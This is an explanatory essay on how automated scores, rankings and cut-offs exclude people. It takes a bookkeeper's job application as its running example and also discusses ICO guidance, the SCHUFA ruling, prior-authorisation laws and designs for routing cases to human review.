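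Straitouri and colleagues estimate the harm as the share of cases in which an unaided person is right and the set lacks the right answer. A designer can therefore estimate it from people's unaided answers before anyone uses the system. The estimate assumes that removing wrong labels never causes a person to miss a right answer that is still there. No experiment can confirm this for a single decision, because the same person would have to make it both with and without the system. A weaker assumption, about how often people succeed on average, is testable, but it gives only upper and lower limits for the harm, which are often far apart.

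They applied the method to the answers from the 2,751-person experiment and to an earlier collection of 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people. Every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm. On the noisiest photographs they analysed, the most accurate systems caused harm in more than 1 per cent of cases. On easier photographs, there was little conflict between high accuracy and low harm. A designer can set a limit on the average harm and use the method to find cut-offs that meet it, sometimes by giving up some accuracy. Like the original guarantee, the limit covers only the average, so the rate of harm can still be much higher for one demographic group.

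The bookkeeper's employer could make a similar check before switching on a gate. It would score the original applications of bookkeepers whom its recruiters had hired without the software and who had done well, then count how many fell below 65. The check would miss good applicants whom the recruiters had also turned down, but it doesn't require knowing how rejected applicants would have done. If 5 of 50 good hires fell below the cut-off, the gate would have excluded one in ten of them. The employer might have filled those jobs with other good people and hardly noticed, but the five would have lost jobs they could do.

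## The case that a ranking excludes people too

Supporters of rankings say that a bookkeeper ranked 410th is still under consideration, because the software hasn't rejected her. Supporters of cut-offs mostly accept this, but object to how recruiters use their discretion. Critics of both positions reply that she is under consideration only if somebody opens her file.

### Reading depth

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

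1. The software sorts *n* applications from best to worst.
2. The reviewer reads only the first *k* and chooses from those.
3. Therefore the other *n* − *k* applicants have no chance, whatever the employer calls the system.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether reviewers stop partway down the list, and where. Reading only the top *k* applicants in a ranking has the same effect as a gate with its cut-off at the score of applicant number *k*. So a recruiter who reads the top 360 of the 1,000 files misses the same 40 qualified applicants as the gate.

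The table below extends the example to other depths, again with invented figures. The last column compares each row with the one above it.

| Files read | Qualified applicants read | Qualified applicants missed | Extra files per extra qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 140 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 110 | 90 | 2.0 |
| 360 | 160 | 40 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 178 | 22 | 7.8 |
| 700 | 192 | 8 | 14.3 |
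| 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 37.5 |

Reading further down the ranking finds more qualified people, but each one takes longer to find. At ten minutes a file, a recruiter would spend 50 hours reading the last 300 files to find eight qualified people. An employer with one job to fill has little reason to spend that time, so the argument doesn't depend on recruiters being careless.

A recruiter who stops at 100 misses 140 qualified applicants, 100 more than the gate refuses. But she would probably stop at 100 with a gate too, since she would still have 360 files to read and no extra time. If the software also sorts the people who pass, a gate at 65 makes a difference only when she would otherwise have read past number 360.

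The gate would reject the bookkeeper's score of 62 however many people applied. With a ranking, her chances depend on the number of applicants. If only 500 similar people had applied, she would have been about 205th, and a recruiter who reads 360 files would have reached her. With 2,000 applicants, she would have been about 820th.

Small errors in the score matter as well. Only three points separate her from 360th place, and Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) found in tests that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Such errors affect a gate too, but an auditor can look up its cut-off. With a ranking, the employer may have no record of where a recruiter stopped reading.

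### Capacity, attention and deference

A ranking or score can become a gate in practice in three ways. When capacity is limited, the reviewer runs out of time or fills the vacancy before she reaches a file. When attention is limited, she opens the file but gives it too little thought for its contents to affect her decision. When she defers to the AI, she reads the file properly but follows the AI's output even though the file supports a different decision.

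Lack of time and deference to the score need different remedies. More hours would let a recruiter read further down the list, but they wouldn't help if she trusts the score over her own judgement. Hiding the score until she has formed a view might reduce deference, but it wouldn't help applicants whose files she never opens. A score can also act as a gate without a list, as when a loan officer handles one application at a time and always follows the score.

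Some of the best evidence that this happens in hiring comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. In 2025 it contacted 37 employers that it thought were probably using automated recruitment tools. Most of those it spoke to thought the legal rules on automated decisions probably didn't apply to them. In the *Introduction* to its findings, published in March 2026, the ICO concluded that 16 of them were probably making automated decisions about candidates.

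The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. The employer has trained the manager to review every score, but the manager concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked the button. It also often saw evidence that managers with many applications were unlikely to review low scorers.

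An example in the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* closely matches the reading-depth argument. In it, an employer's software emails a rejection to everyone below a pass mark and ranks the rest. Managers interview the highest scorers and reject the others by hand, without considering every application. The ICO classes both sets of rejections as solely automated decisions.

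The ICO treats one kind of hard gate more leniently. If software rejects everyone who answers "no" to a question about whether they may work in the UK, the ICO doesn't count that as automated decision-making, because a person fixed the required answer in advance and the software only applies it. So the legal rules on automated decisions sometimes don't apply to a hard gate, even though they apply to an unread ranking.

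These findings can't show how common the problem is, because the ICO chose employers it expected to be using such tools, and *Recruitment rewired* describes the work as voluntary engagement, not an audit. The examples also reflect the regulator's interpretation of the law, and the ICO (2026) was still consulting on the accompanying draft guidance that spring.

### Demotion on social media

Online platforms often deliberately rank posts lower when they come close to breaking the platforms' rules. YouTube and Facebook call such posts borderline content. In *Do Not Recommend?* (2022), Tarleton Gillespie, a researcher at Microsoft and Cornell University, calls this practice reduction.

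To find the posts, a platform has people rate a sample, then trains a classifier on their ratings to score millions of others. Facebook seems to use the same classifiers for removal and reduction, taking down the posts with the highest scores and demoting those that fall just short. YouTube trained a separate classifier for borderline videos. It says it gives the raters extra time and encourages them to research a video's claims.

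YouTube's system picks a few hundred candidate videos for each user and ranks them. If it ranks a borderline video lower, the video may still reach someone whose viewing history matches it closely. But if it leaves the video out of the candidates, the user will never see it among her recommendations, however far she scrolls. That is a hard gate within the recommendations, even though people can still find the video by looking for it.

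Platforms reduce the visibility of content on a large scale. Gillespie (2022), in *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, quotes a July 2021 statement from Facebook about COVID-19 misinformation. The company said it had removed more than 18 million items and had labelled and reduced the visibility of more than 167 million, about nine times as many.

Gillespie argues that reduction escapes the scrutiny that removal gets because it leaves no trace. Authors can see when a platform has deleted their video, but a demoted video looks the same as before and gets fewer views. The author can't prove that the platform intervened, because a video has no normal number of views to compare with. Views depend on who happens to see the video early, what else is competing for attention and what is in the news. When Gillespie was writing, platforms also left reduction out of their transparency reports.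 The EU's Digital Services Act has since required platforms to give users reasons for demoting their posts.

Gillespie suggests that platforms may find this obscurity convenient. Removing a post invites accusations of censorship, while demoting it is less noticeable and lets the platform keep earning money from people who seek the post out. These explanations come partly from informal conversations with platform employees, so outsiders can't easily check them. He thinks reduction may be platforms' most mature response so far, but wants people to treat it as content moderation and hold platforms accountable for it.

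This complicates Goldman's argument for milder remedies. Demoting a single post may be more proportionate than removing it, but a platform that can demote posts unnoticed may do so far more often.

American constitutional law also treats demoting speech and removing it as closely related. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021), Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, cites a Supreme Court ruling that laws burdening speech and laws banning it differ only in degree. A law requiring platforms to demote certain posts would therefore face the same strict test as one requiring them to delete those posts. The ruling limits governments, so private platforms can still demote what they like.

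The difference in degree still matters to the person affected. Keller reports that when Facebook demoted posts that fact-checkers had rated false, views fell by 80 per cent on average. Someone whose post is demoted in this way keeps about a fifth of the audience on average, but an applicant whose file nobody opens has no chance of the job.

### When a score is the decision

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a score that worked like a gate. A lender had refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some entries that she said were wrong.

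SCHUFA told OQ that her score was 85.96 per cent, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). It outlined its method but cited trade secrecy in refusing to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

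SCHUFA in effect argued that it supplied only an annotation. A bank employee had made the final decision, as Noguera (2024) points out in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*. But the Wiesbaden court had found that the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score was too low. The Court of Justice therefore held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

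The judges also worried about a gap in protection that could have left OQ without an explanation of the score. Under the GDPR, people have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA could withhold that information by arguing that it had decided nothing. The bank couldn't provide it, because a lender generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

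The ruling supports the critics' principle that the effect of an output matters more than its name. It is weaker evidence about how bank employees behave. The judgment gives no percentage for "almost all cases" and doesn't specify how much reliance counts as drawing strongly. A high refusal rate also doesn't prove that employees defer to the score. If low scores do identify people who are unlikely to repay, an employee who judged each application independently would also refuse most low-scoring applicants.

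Nathan Genicot, who wrote the Verfassungsblog article, welcomes the ruling but sees a practical difficulty. The same score can count as a decision at a bank that relies on it alone but not at one that treats it as one factor among several. SCHUFA has to know in advance whether the extra duties apply, but it can't foresee every use of its scores. One solution he suggests is to treat all credit agencies' scores as decisions.

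The reasoning may reach well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner discussed what it meant for AI systems that prepare decisions for people. The same argument seems to apply to a ranked list if a recruiter rejects nearly everyone below a certain place because of their rank.

### Decisions made in stages

Two years before the ruling, Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examined how Article 22 applies when a process has several stages, some automated and some human. They identified five complications, which the bookkeeper's case can illustrate:

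1. A process can involve people in general and still be automatic for some applicants. The recruiter may read 360 files carefully without opening the bookkeeper's.
2. It is unclear where the decision takes place. It could be when the software scores the bookkeeper, when the recruiter stops reading, or when somebody sends the rejections.
3. It is unclear whether a decision counts as significant because of what it could do to people or only because of what it does to a particular person. The same sorting helps the applicant in fifth place and hurts the one in 410th.
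4. An early automated stage can rule out an outcome despite later human input. If the software never retrieves the bookkeeper's application, the recruiter can't choose her.
5. A focus on the final stage can distract from the importance of earlier ones. A fair interview is no help to someone who never gets that far.

Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find clear, fair and consistent answers for many realistic systems. The SCHUFA ruling partly settles where the decision takes place, though the answer depends on how the lender uses the score. The ICO has since addressed selective human input by saying that human involvement must extend to every candidate, not just the high scorers.

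Government decisions can also have stages. *When is a decision automated?* describes a tool that the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to support visa decisions. The tool sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Even a caseworker who then considered an application carefully would have started with a risk level that nationality had helped determine.

### Why a ranking is still easier to undo

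Defenders of rankings can accept all the arithmetic and still argue that a ranking is easier to correct than a gate. The depth *k* to which a recruiter reads the list is only a habit, and she can easily change it without anyone changing the software. She can also sort the list by experience or date, or ignore the order.

The ICO's examples support this reply. In one, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, can consult other material such as CVs, and then decides on each person. The software ranks the candidates, but the ICO accepts that a human makes the decisions. The same product could therefore be a soft ranking at one employer and a de facto gate at another.

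Differences between recruiters also give applicants more chances. Suppose the bookkeeper applies to ten employers with similar software, and each recruiter independently has a one in five chance of reading as far as her file. The chance that at least one of them reads it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If all ten used a gate with a cutoff above her score, her chance would be zero. The advantage shrinks if recruiters tend to stop at the same place, such as the end of the first screen.

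The advantage also shrinks once the employer sends rejections. The bookkeeper's rejection email is equally final whether a manager or the software sent it.

Critics can add that a ranking may look more open than it is because someone could always read further down the list. The employers that told the ICO they were only supporting human decisions had less reason to provide the safeguards that the law requires for automated ones, and they could hardly have mistaken a gate for decision support.

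A ranking excludes people when reviewers never look below a certain point, so not every ranking is a gate. Nobody can tell from the software alone whether reviewers stop at such a point.

### Evidence that would settle it

Recruitment software could record which files each recruiter opens and for how long. If recruiters rarely open files below a certain rank, the ranking is acting as a gate because they have limited capacity. If they open the lower files for only a few seconds, the cause is more likely limited attention. Deference is harder to detect this way, because a recruiter can study a file for ten minutes and still go along with the score.

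Interview counts alone can't show whether a ranking excludes people. If nobody below 360th place gets an interview, the recruiter may never have looked at those applications, or she may have looked and found them weaker, as one would expect if the ranking were accurate. Researchers can separate these explanations by showing the same application to different recruiters at different ranks. Researchers can also test whether recruiters defer to the scores by attaching different scores to the same application, including some that are clearly wrong.

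An employer could also compare the two systems directly by using a gate for a random half of its vacancies and a ranking for the other half, then counting how many people hired through the ranking fell below the gate's cut-off. The critics would expect almost none, while the ranking's defenders would expect some of the 40 qualified people whom the gate refuses to get jobs.

Even good data wouldn't settle what counts as exclusion. A recruiter who reads one in every hundred of the lower-ranked applications, chosen at random, hasn't completely excluded anyone, but each of those applicants has only a 1 per cent chance of being read.

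## The case for combining automatic decisions with human review

The three positions so far each recommend one arrangement for every applicant. A fourth view is that the organisation should choose case by case. Some applications are easier to judge than others, and some mistakes do far more harm, so software could decide some cases and people the rest. The difficulty is deciding which cases go where. Five designs divide the applications differently: by whether the answer is yes or no, by the model's confidence, by whether a person's judgement differs from the model's output, by how many good candidates the employer needs, and by chance.

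### Software that can accept but not refuse

In one-way automation, software may approve a case by itself, but only a person may refuse one. The argument is that wrong approvals and wrong refusals hurt different people. An insurer that wrongly approves a scan loses some money, but if it wrongly refuses one, the patient may get sicker.

American states have written this design into health insurance law. Many treatments there need prior authorisation, which means the insurer must approve them before a doctor gives them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, forbids software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician competent in the medical issue may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers can probably still let software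 approve requests, because the ban doesn't mention approvals. One sentence in the bill, read alone, seems to reserve every finding of medical necessity for a clinician, but it refers back to a provision about denials and changes.

Insurers are already more likely to use or explore AI for approving requests than for denying them. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states. Among those selling individual major medical cover, 68 per cent were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorisation requests, and 12 per cent to deny them.

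The Kansas researchers also describe laws that other states passed in 2025, and National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) covers several later ones. These laws differ in how much human judgement they require.

| State | Year passed | Rule for refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2025 | A health care provider must review the request independently |
| Nebraska | 2025 | AI output may not be the sole basis |
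| Texas | 2025 | AI may not make the decision, and insurers may use it only for administration and fraud detection |
| Georgia | 2026 | A person must conduct a review in which a clinical peer takes part |
| Iowa | 2026 | AI may do the first review but may not be the sole basis |
| Utah | 2026 | The reviewer must use independent medical judgement |
| Washington | 2026 | A licensed clinician must decide, and insurers must report the share of denials that AI aided |

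By July 2026, Becker's Payer Issues had counted seven new state laws on AI in health insurance that year (*7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*, 2026). Indiana's law stops insurers from relying on AI alone to downcode a claim (pay it at a lower rate) unless a health professional has reviewed the patient's record (Holland & Knight, 2026).

A ban on using AI as the sole basis for a decision is easy to satisfy, because a clinician who glances at the software's recommendation and agrees with it has arguably supplied another basis. California's and Washington's laws are harder to satisfy this way, because they list what the clinician must consider.

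None of these laws changes what the insurer gains from refusing. A pilot in Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, combines human review with a financial incentive to refuse. The pilot, called WISeR, began in six states in January 2026 and requires advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private companies review the requests, often with AI. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services runs the pilot. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a clinician to review every refusal, but it also gives the companies a share of the savings from refusals, which they lose if an appeal succeeds.

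Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that by March the agency had written to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. Cohen (2026) describes widespread delays and denials of care in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. Cohen writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued to get the records. The human review requirement didn't prevent these problems, but this evidence doesn't establish how many refusals were wrong, or whether the AI, the payments or a rushed launch was to blame.

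The design risks backlogs, because everyone the software can't approve has to wait for a person to review their request. California sets deadlines of five business days for ordinary requests and 72 hours for urgent ones.

One-way automation also saves little work when most applicants are refused. If the bookkeeper's employer let its software pass the 360 applicants who scored 65 or more, the recruiter would still have to read the file of each of the other 640 before refusing them. At ten minutes each, that would take about 107 hours.

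### Sending uncertain cases to a person

The employer could save much of that time by letting the software turn down applicants who are very unlikely to be qualified. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow, a computer scientist who studied machines for reading printed characters, worked out that software should hand a case to a person when the expected cost of its own error exceeds the cost of review.

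Let *p* be the probability that an applicant is qualified. Let *E* be the cost of wrongly excluding someone, *A* the cost of wrongly admitting someone and *R* the cost of having a recruiter read the file. Assume for now that the recruiter is always right. The employer has three options:

- Refusing the applicant unread costs *p* × *E* on average.
- Admitting her unread costs (1 − *p*) × *A* on average.
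- Reading her file costs *R*.

Refusing an applicant costs less than reviewing them when *p* is below *R*/*E*, and admitting them costs less than reviewing them when *p* is above 1 − *R*/*A*. The recruiter reviews everyone between these two cut-offs. If review is so expensive that the lower cut-off would be above the upper one, the employer is better off reviewing nobody and using a single gate.

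Suppose admitting an applicant now means giving her a short phone interview. A wasted interview costs the employer $20, missing a qualified applicant costs $90, and reading a file costs $9. The lower cut-off is 9/90, or 10 per cent, and the upper one is 1 − 9/20, or 55 per cent. The table shows the rule applied to the same 1,000 applicants, with the average cost per person in each group.

| Rank | Share qualified | Interview unread | Refuse unread | Read the file | Cheapest |
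|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 60% | $8 | $54 | $9 | Interview |
| 101–200 | 50% | $10 | $45 | $9 | Read |
| 201–360 | 31% | $14 | $28 | $9 | Read |
| 361–500 | 13% | $17 | $12 | $9 | Read |
| 501–700 | 7% | $19 | $6 | $9 | Refuse |
| 701–1,000 | 3% | $19 | $2 | $9 | Refuse |

The recruiter reads 400 files, including the bookkeeper's at number 410. The whole process costs $6,380, compared with $9,000 for reading every file and $7,600 for interviewing the top 360 applicants without reading their files and rejecting the rest.

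These savings depend on the recruiter's accuracy. If her mistakes cost an average of $4 a file, reading the bookkeeper's application costs $13 in total, and refusing it unread becomes slightly cheaper. Computer scientists have therefore extended Chow's rule to account for the person who receives the case. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel call this learning to defer. The model refers a case only if the reviewer is likely to do enough better than the model to justify the cost.

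For example, a model's predictions might be equally uncertain for an applicant with a career gap and one with a foreign diploma. If recruiters judge career gaps well but do no better than chance on foreign diplomas, only the applicant with the gap is worth referring to them. To learn this, the model needs a record of recruiters' past decisions and how they turned out, and that record goes out of date when the staff change.

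The choice of which costs to count can matter more than the mathematics. The $90 covers only the employer's loss from missing a good bookkeeper. If the employer also counted the applicant's loss and raised the figure to $400, the lower cut-off would fall to about 2 per cent, and the recruiter would have to read every file below the top 100.

Chow's rule also depends on accurate estimates of the model's uncertainty. If the model wrongly gives the bookkeeper a 2 per cent chance of being qualified, the software rejects her and no person looks at her file. The model's confident errors are the most dangerous, and this design sends none of them to review.

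Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) reports that software marks written answers in Texas school exams and people review a quarter of the scores. In spring 2026, schools asked the state to re-mark 64,489 reading answers, and it raised more than 13,300 scores. Software had given 58 per cent of the original marks and people 42 per cent. Because schools chose which answers to challenge, these shares don't show whether software or people mark more accurately. But the raised scores show that many low marks stood until a school complained.

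### A second reader when the scores disagree

Virginia Tech's essay-reading system brings in a second person when the human and AI scores differ by more than two points, however confident the model is. This can expose a confident mistake by the model if the first reader scores the essay differently enough.

Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, reports that the university wanted help because it had received 57,622 applications for 7,000 places and its 200 readers were finishing later each year. Reading each applicant's four essays once, at about two minutes per essay, takes roughly 7,700 hours in total. The university expects to save at least 8,000 hours, which is about what it would save by removing one of the two human readers from every essay. The estimate therefore leaves little room for extra readings when the scores disagree.

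The design can't catch a mistake that the person and the model both make. The university trained its model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. If the training data included past readers' scores, the model may have learned their habits, such as favoring polished prose, and would agree with readers who have the same habits.

University of Cambridge researchers (2026) compared several AI systems with human examiners on students' coursework and exam answers, and their results suggest where shared mistakes might occur. The systems matched the examiners' broad grade bands between 35 and 65 per cent of the time. They tended to undervalue the best work and overvalue the weakest, and they gave too much credit for length, vocabulary and complex sentences.

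Suppose an excellent essay deserves 11, but a tired reader gives it 8. A model that undervalues top work may also give it 8, and nobody will read the essay again. If a careful reader gives it 11 instead, the disagreement with the model will trigger a second reading, so only the accurate score gets checked. The Cambridge systems were not Virginia Tech's and marked a different kind of writing, so they don't prove that the university's model fails on outstanding essays, but they are a reason to test it on them.

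Even if it works, this design takes a lot of staff time, because a person has to read everything once. Virginia Tech can replace one of two readers, but an employer with only one recruiter reading each file would save no staff time.

### Shortlists with a promised number of qualified people

An employer that can't read every application has to decide how long its shortlist should be. The bookkeeper's employer fixed a cut-off of 65 and accepted however many qualified people it produced. *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection* (Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez, 2022) presents an algorithm that instead lets the employer choose how many qualified people it wants on the shortlist, then finds the highest cut-off that should produce that many.

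The algorithm needs a calibration set, here *n* past applicants whom the employer knows to be qualified or not. For any cut-off *t*, it calculates δ(*t*), the share of the calibration set who were both qualified and scored at least *t*. If that share is 12 per cent, a new pool of 1,000 applicants should contain about 120 such people. The estimate could be too high by chance, so the algorithm allows for an error margin:

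ε = √( ln(2/α) / 2*n* )

Here α is the risk that the employer will accept of the promise failing. To get *k* qualified people from a pool of *m*, the algorithm chooses the highest cut-off for which

δ(*t*) ≥ *k*/*m* + ε

Suppose the employer wants 100 qualified bookkeepers out of its 1,000 applicants and accepts a 10 per cent risk. If past applicants closely resemble the new ones, the shortlist would have to be about this long:

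| Past applicants with known results | Error margin ε | Qualified people to aim for | Approximate shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 112 | 210 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 139 | 290 |
| 200 | 0.087 | 187 | 620 |

An employer that knows little about past applicants has to read more files. The bookkeeper, ranked 410th, would make the shortlist only if the employer had the smallest calibration set. An ordinary cut-off does not adjust for how little the employer knows, so applicants suffer for the employer's ignorance.

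Wang and colleagues tested the method on US Census records, using employment as a stand-in for being qualified. They drew pools of 100 people and asked for five qualified people from each. The method's shortlists contained enough qualified people on average, while those from three common methods without a guarantee did not. When the researchers made the model less accurate, the algorithm compensated by producing longer shortlists.

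The guarantee applies to the average over many pools, so one vacancy might produce 85 qualified people and the next 115. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, even a model whose probabilities are correct on average can't guarantee the number for every pool. They do give a weaker guarantee for a single shortlist, under which an employer that aims for 100 qualified people can be 80 per cent sure of getting at least 78.

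As with prediction sets, the average can hide a shortage of qualified people from a minority group. Another version of the algorithm sets a separate cut-off for each group and adds more people from groups with poor data. An American employer probably couldn't use this version for race or sex, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employment tests from having different cut-offs based on either.

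The method assumes that applicants don't tailor their applications to the software. It also needs results for people across the whole range of scores, which the selective labels problem makes hard to get. Its guarantee is to the employer, which gets what it asked for if 112 of the 200 qualified applicants are on the shortlist, even though the other 88 are excluded.

### Lotteries and random reading

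Some of those 88 will have missed the shortlist by a point or two. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that such people should have a chance of getting in. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a person has a claim to something when fairness requires that she receive it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, fairness requires giving each an equal chance. Broome thinks it implausible that a patient with an only slightly weaker claim should have no chance.

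His solution is a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims are more likely to win:

chance of winning a draw = person's claim / sum of all claims still in the draw

If two patients' claims to a kidney rest only on their chances of surviving with it, and those chances are 51 and 49 per cent, a weighted lottery gives them 51 and 49 per cent chances of receiving it. Jain and colleagues add that a model's scores are only estimates, so a system that always picks the higher score treats small differences as more certain than they are. A lottery also makes it less likely that employers using the same model will all refuse the same person.

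The obvious objection to a lottery is that it ignores real differences between people. The philosopher Brad Hooker raised this with Broome, using the example of one person who needs a medicine to stay alive and another who needs it to save a finger. If the second person won the draw, Hooker wrote, "a great unfairness would occur". An employer could object in much the same way if the draw picked a mediocre bookkeeper over an outstanding one.

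Jain and colleagues reply that the lottery needn't include everyone. In one version, the strongest candidates take half the places, and a weighted draw among the next group fills the rest. With 360 places, the bookkeeper's employer would pass the top 180 automatically and draw the other 180 from the applicants ranked 181st to 540th. If it weighted the draw by each group's share of qualified people, the bookkeeper would have a slightly better than one in three chance. The employer would get about 148 qualified people instead of 160.

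The researchers measured this loss on Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people who had received no help such as job training. They tried to identify the quarter most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year. On average, 63.3 per cent of those with the highest predicted risk stayed unemployed that long. Filling half the places by lottery among people near the cut-off lowered the figure by only 0.8 percentage points.

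They reduced the loss further by training 11 models of the same type on different samples of the data and using the lottery only where the models disagreed. People whom every model selected got a place, and people whom only some selected entered a lottery weighted by how many models had chosen them. With one type of model, this put about a third of the places into the lottery and lost 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for a lottery of the same size near the cut-off.

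The reply works well against Hooker's example, because nobody with an overwhelming claim has to enter the draw. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks applicants have no claim to a private employer's job, or that even a small difference in merit should decide who gets it. A critic who holds the second view would have to show that the model can measure small differences reliably. Jain and colleagues limit their proposal to scarce goods that people compete for. They oppose lotteries in criminal trials, where the court must judge each defendant separately.

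Recruiters are inconsistent, so hiring already involves some luck. But Jain and colleagues don't accept this as a substitute for a lottery, because prejudice can put the same groups at a disadvantage every time.

An employer can also check its software by having a recruiter read a random sample of the files it refuses. Under the two cut-offs worked out with Chow's rule, the software refuses 500 people unread, of whom 22 are qualified. If the recruiter reads 50 of those files, she should find about two qualified people, though finding none or as many as five wouldn't be surprising in so small a sample. But if she found ten, the model would have badly underrated the group, and the employer should lower its cut-off.

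Reading files at random exposes the model's confident mistakes, which would never reach a recruiter under Chow's rule alone. It is a poor way to find staff, since the 50 files cost $450 to read and the two people the recruiter finds are worth about $200 to the employer. The check works best if the employer mixes the 50 files, unmarked, with the 400 the recruiter is already reading, because she might judge applicants more harshly if she knew the software had rejected them.

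## What each kind of error costs, and to whom

The employer's $200 gain from finding two overlooked bookkeepers doesn't include what the jobs are worth to the bookkeepers. The applicant bears most of the loss from a wrongful exclusion, while a wrongful admission mostly harms the organisation or third parties, such as the target of a threatening post. The organisation chooses the cut-off and has little reason to count other people's losses.

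### Choosing a cut-off from the costs

If nobody can read the files, Chow's rule reduces to a single cut-off. Let *p* again be the probability that an applicant is qualified, and write cA and cE for the costs of a wrongful admission and a wrongful exclusion. Admitting her is cheaper than refusing her when (1 − *p*) × cA is less than *p* × cE, or

*p* > cA / (cA + cE)

If wrongly excluding someone does as much harm as wrongly admitting someone, the organisation should admit anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified. If wrongful exclusion does three times as much harm, it should admit anyone with a better than 25 per cent chance of being qualified.

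The employer considering the bookkeeper loses $20 on a wasted phone interview and $90 when it misses a qualified applicant, so it should interview applicants whose chance of being qualified is above 20/110, or about 18 per cent. Of the applicants ranked 201st to 360th, 31 per cent are qualified, compared with 13 per cent of those ranked 361st to 500th. The employer would therefore interview the top 360 and reject the bookkeeper. If the applicant's own loss were included, missing a qualified applicant would count as a $400 loss. The cut-off would then fall to about 5 per cent, and the employer would interview everyone down to 700th place.

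The formula also shows what an existing cut-off implies. An employer that interviews exactly the top 360 is acting as if a wrongful exclusion is between about two and seven times as bad as a wrongful admission, even if nobody there has thought about it. That ratio is easier to debate than a score of 65.

### When a second look pays

Suppose a recruiter now reads every application that the gate refused. Call the number of wrongly excluded people *W* and the number of rightly excluded people *R*. The recruiter rescues a share *r* of the first group, mistakenly lets in a share *a* of the second, and spends *k* on each file. Her review is worth the money when

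*r* × *W* × cE > *a* × *R* × cA + *k* × (*W* + *R*)

The gate at 65 excludes 40 qualified people (*W*) and 600 unqualified ones (*R*). If the recruiter reviews them all, rescuing half of the qualified people and letting in 5 per cent of the unqualified ones, she rescues 20 and wrongly admits 30. These rates are invented, but experiments can measure real ones. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the review does more harm than good even if her time is free. If a wrongful exclusion is three times as harmful as a wrongful admission, the rescues are worth 60 against a loss of 30, before the employer pays for 640 readings.

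Those readings cost a lot. The table uses the earlier figures of $20 for a wrongful admission and $9 to read a file.

| Cost of a wrongful exclusion | Value of 20 rescues | Cost of 30 wrongful admissions | Cost of reading | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $400 | $600 | $5,760 | −$5,960 |
| $60 | $1,200 | $600 | $5,760 | −$5,160 |
| $90 | $1,800 | $600 | $5,760 | −$4,560 |
| $400 | $8,000 | $600 | $5,760 | +$1,640 |

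The recruiter correctly turns down 95 per cent of the unqualified people she reads about, but there are 15 of them for every qualified one, so she still accepts about three unqualified people for every four qualified people in the pool.

Even at $400, reading the whole pile is wasteful. The 140 files ranked 361st to 500th contain 18 of the 40 qualified people, and reading only those would gain about $2,220. Reading the other 500 files would lose about $580. If the recruiter is equally good throughout the pile, she should start just below the cut-off and stop well before the end.

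Of the $400, the applicant loses $310 and the employer loses $90. An employer that considers only its own loss will skip the review, even though the review would be worthwhile if both losses counted. This is probably the best economic argument for a law requiring human review, but it depends on how good the reviewers are.

### Removing posts and hiding them

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it had been taking down too much content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta raised the score a post must reach before its automated systems remove it, and switched off some systems that made too many errors. It also began to rely more on users' reports for less serious violations.

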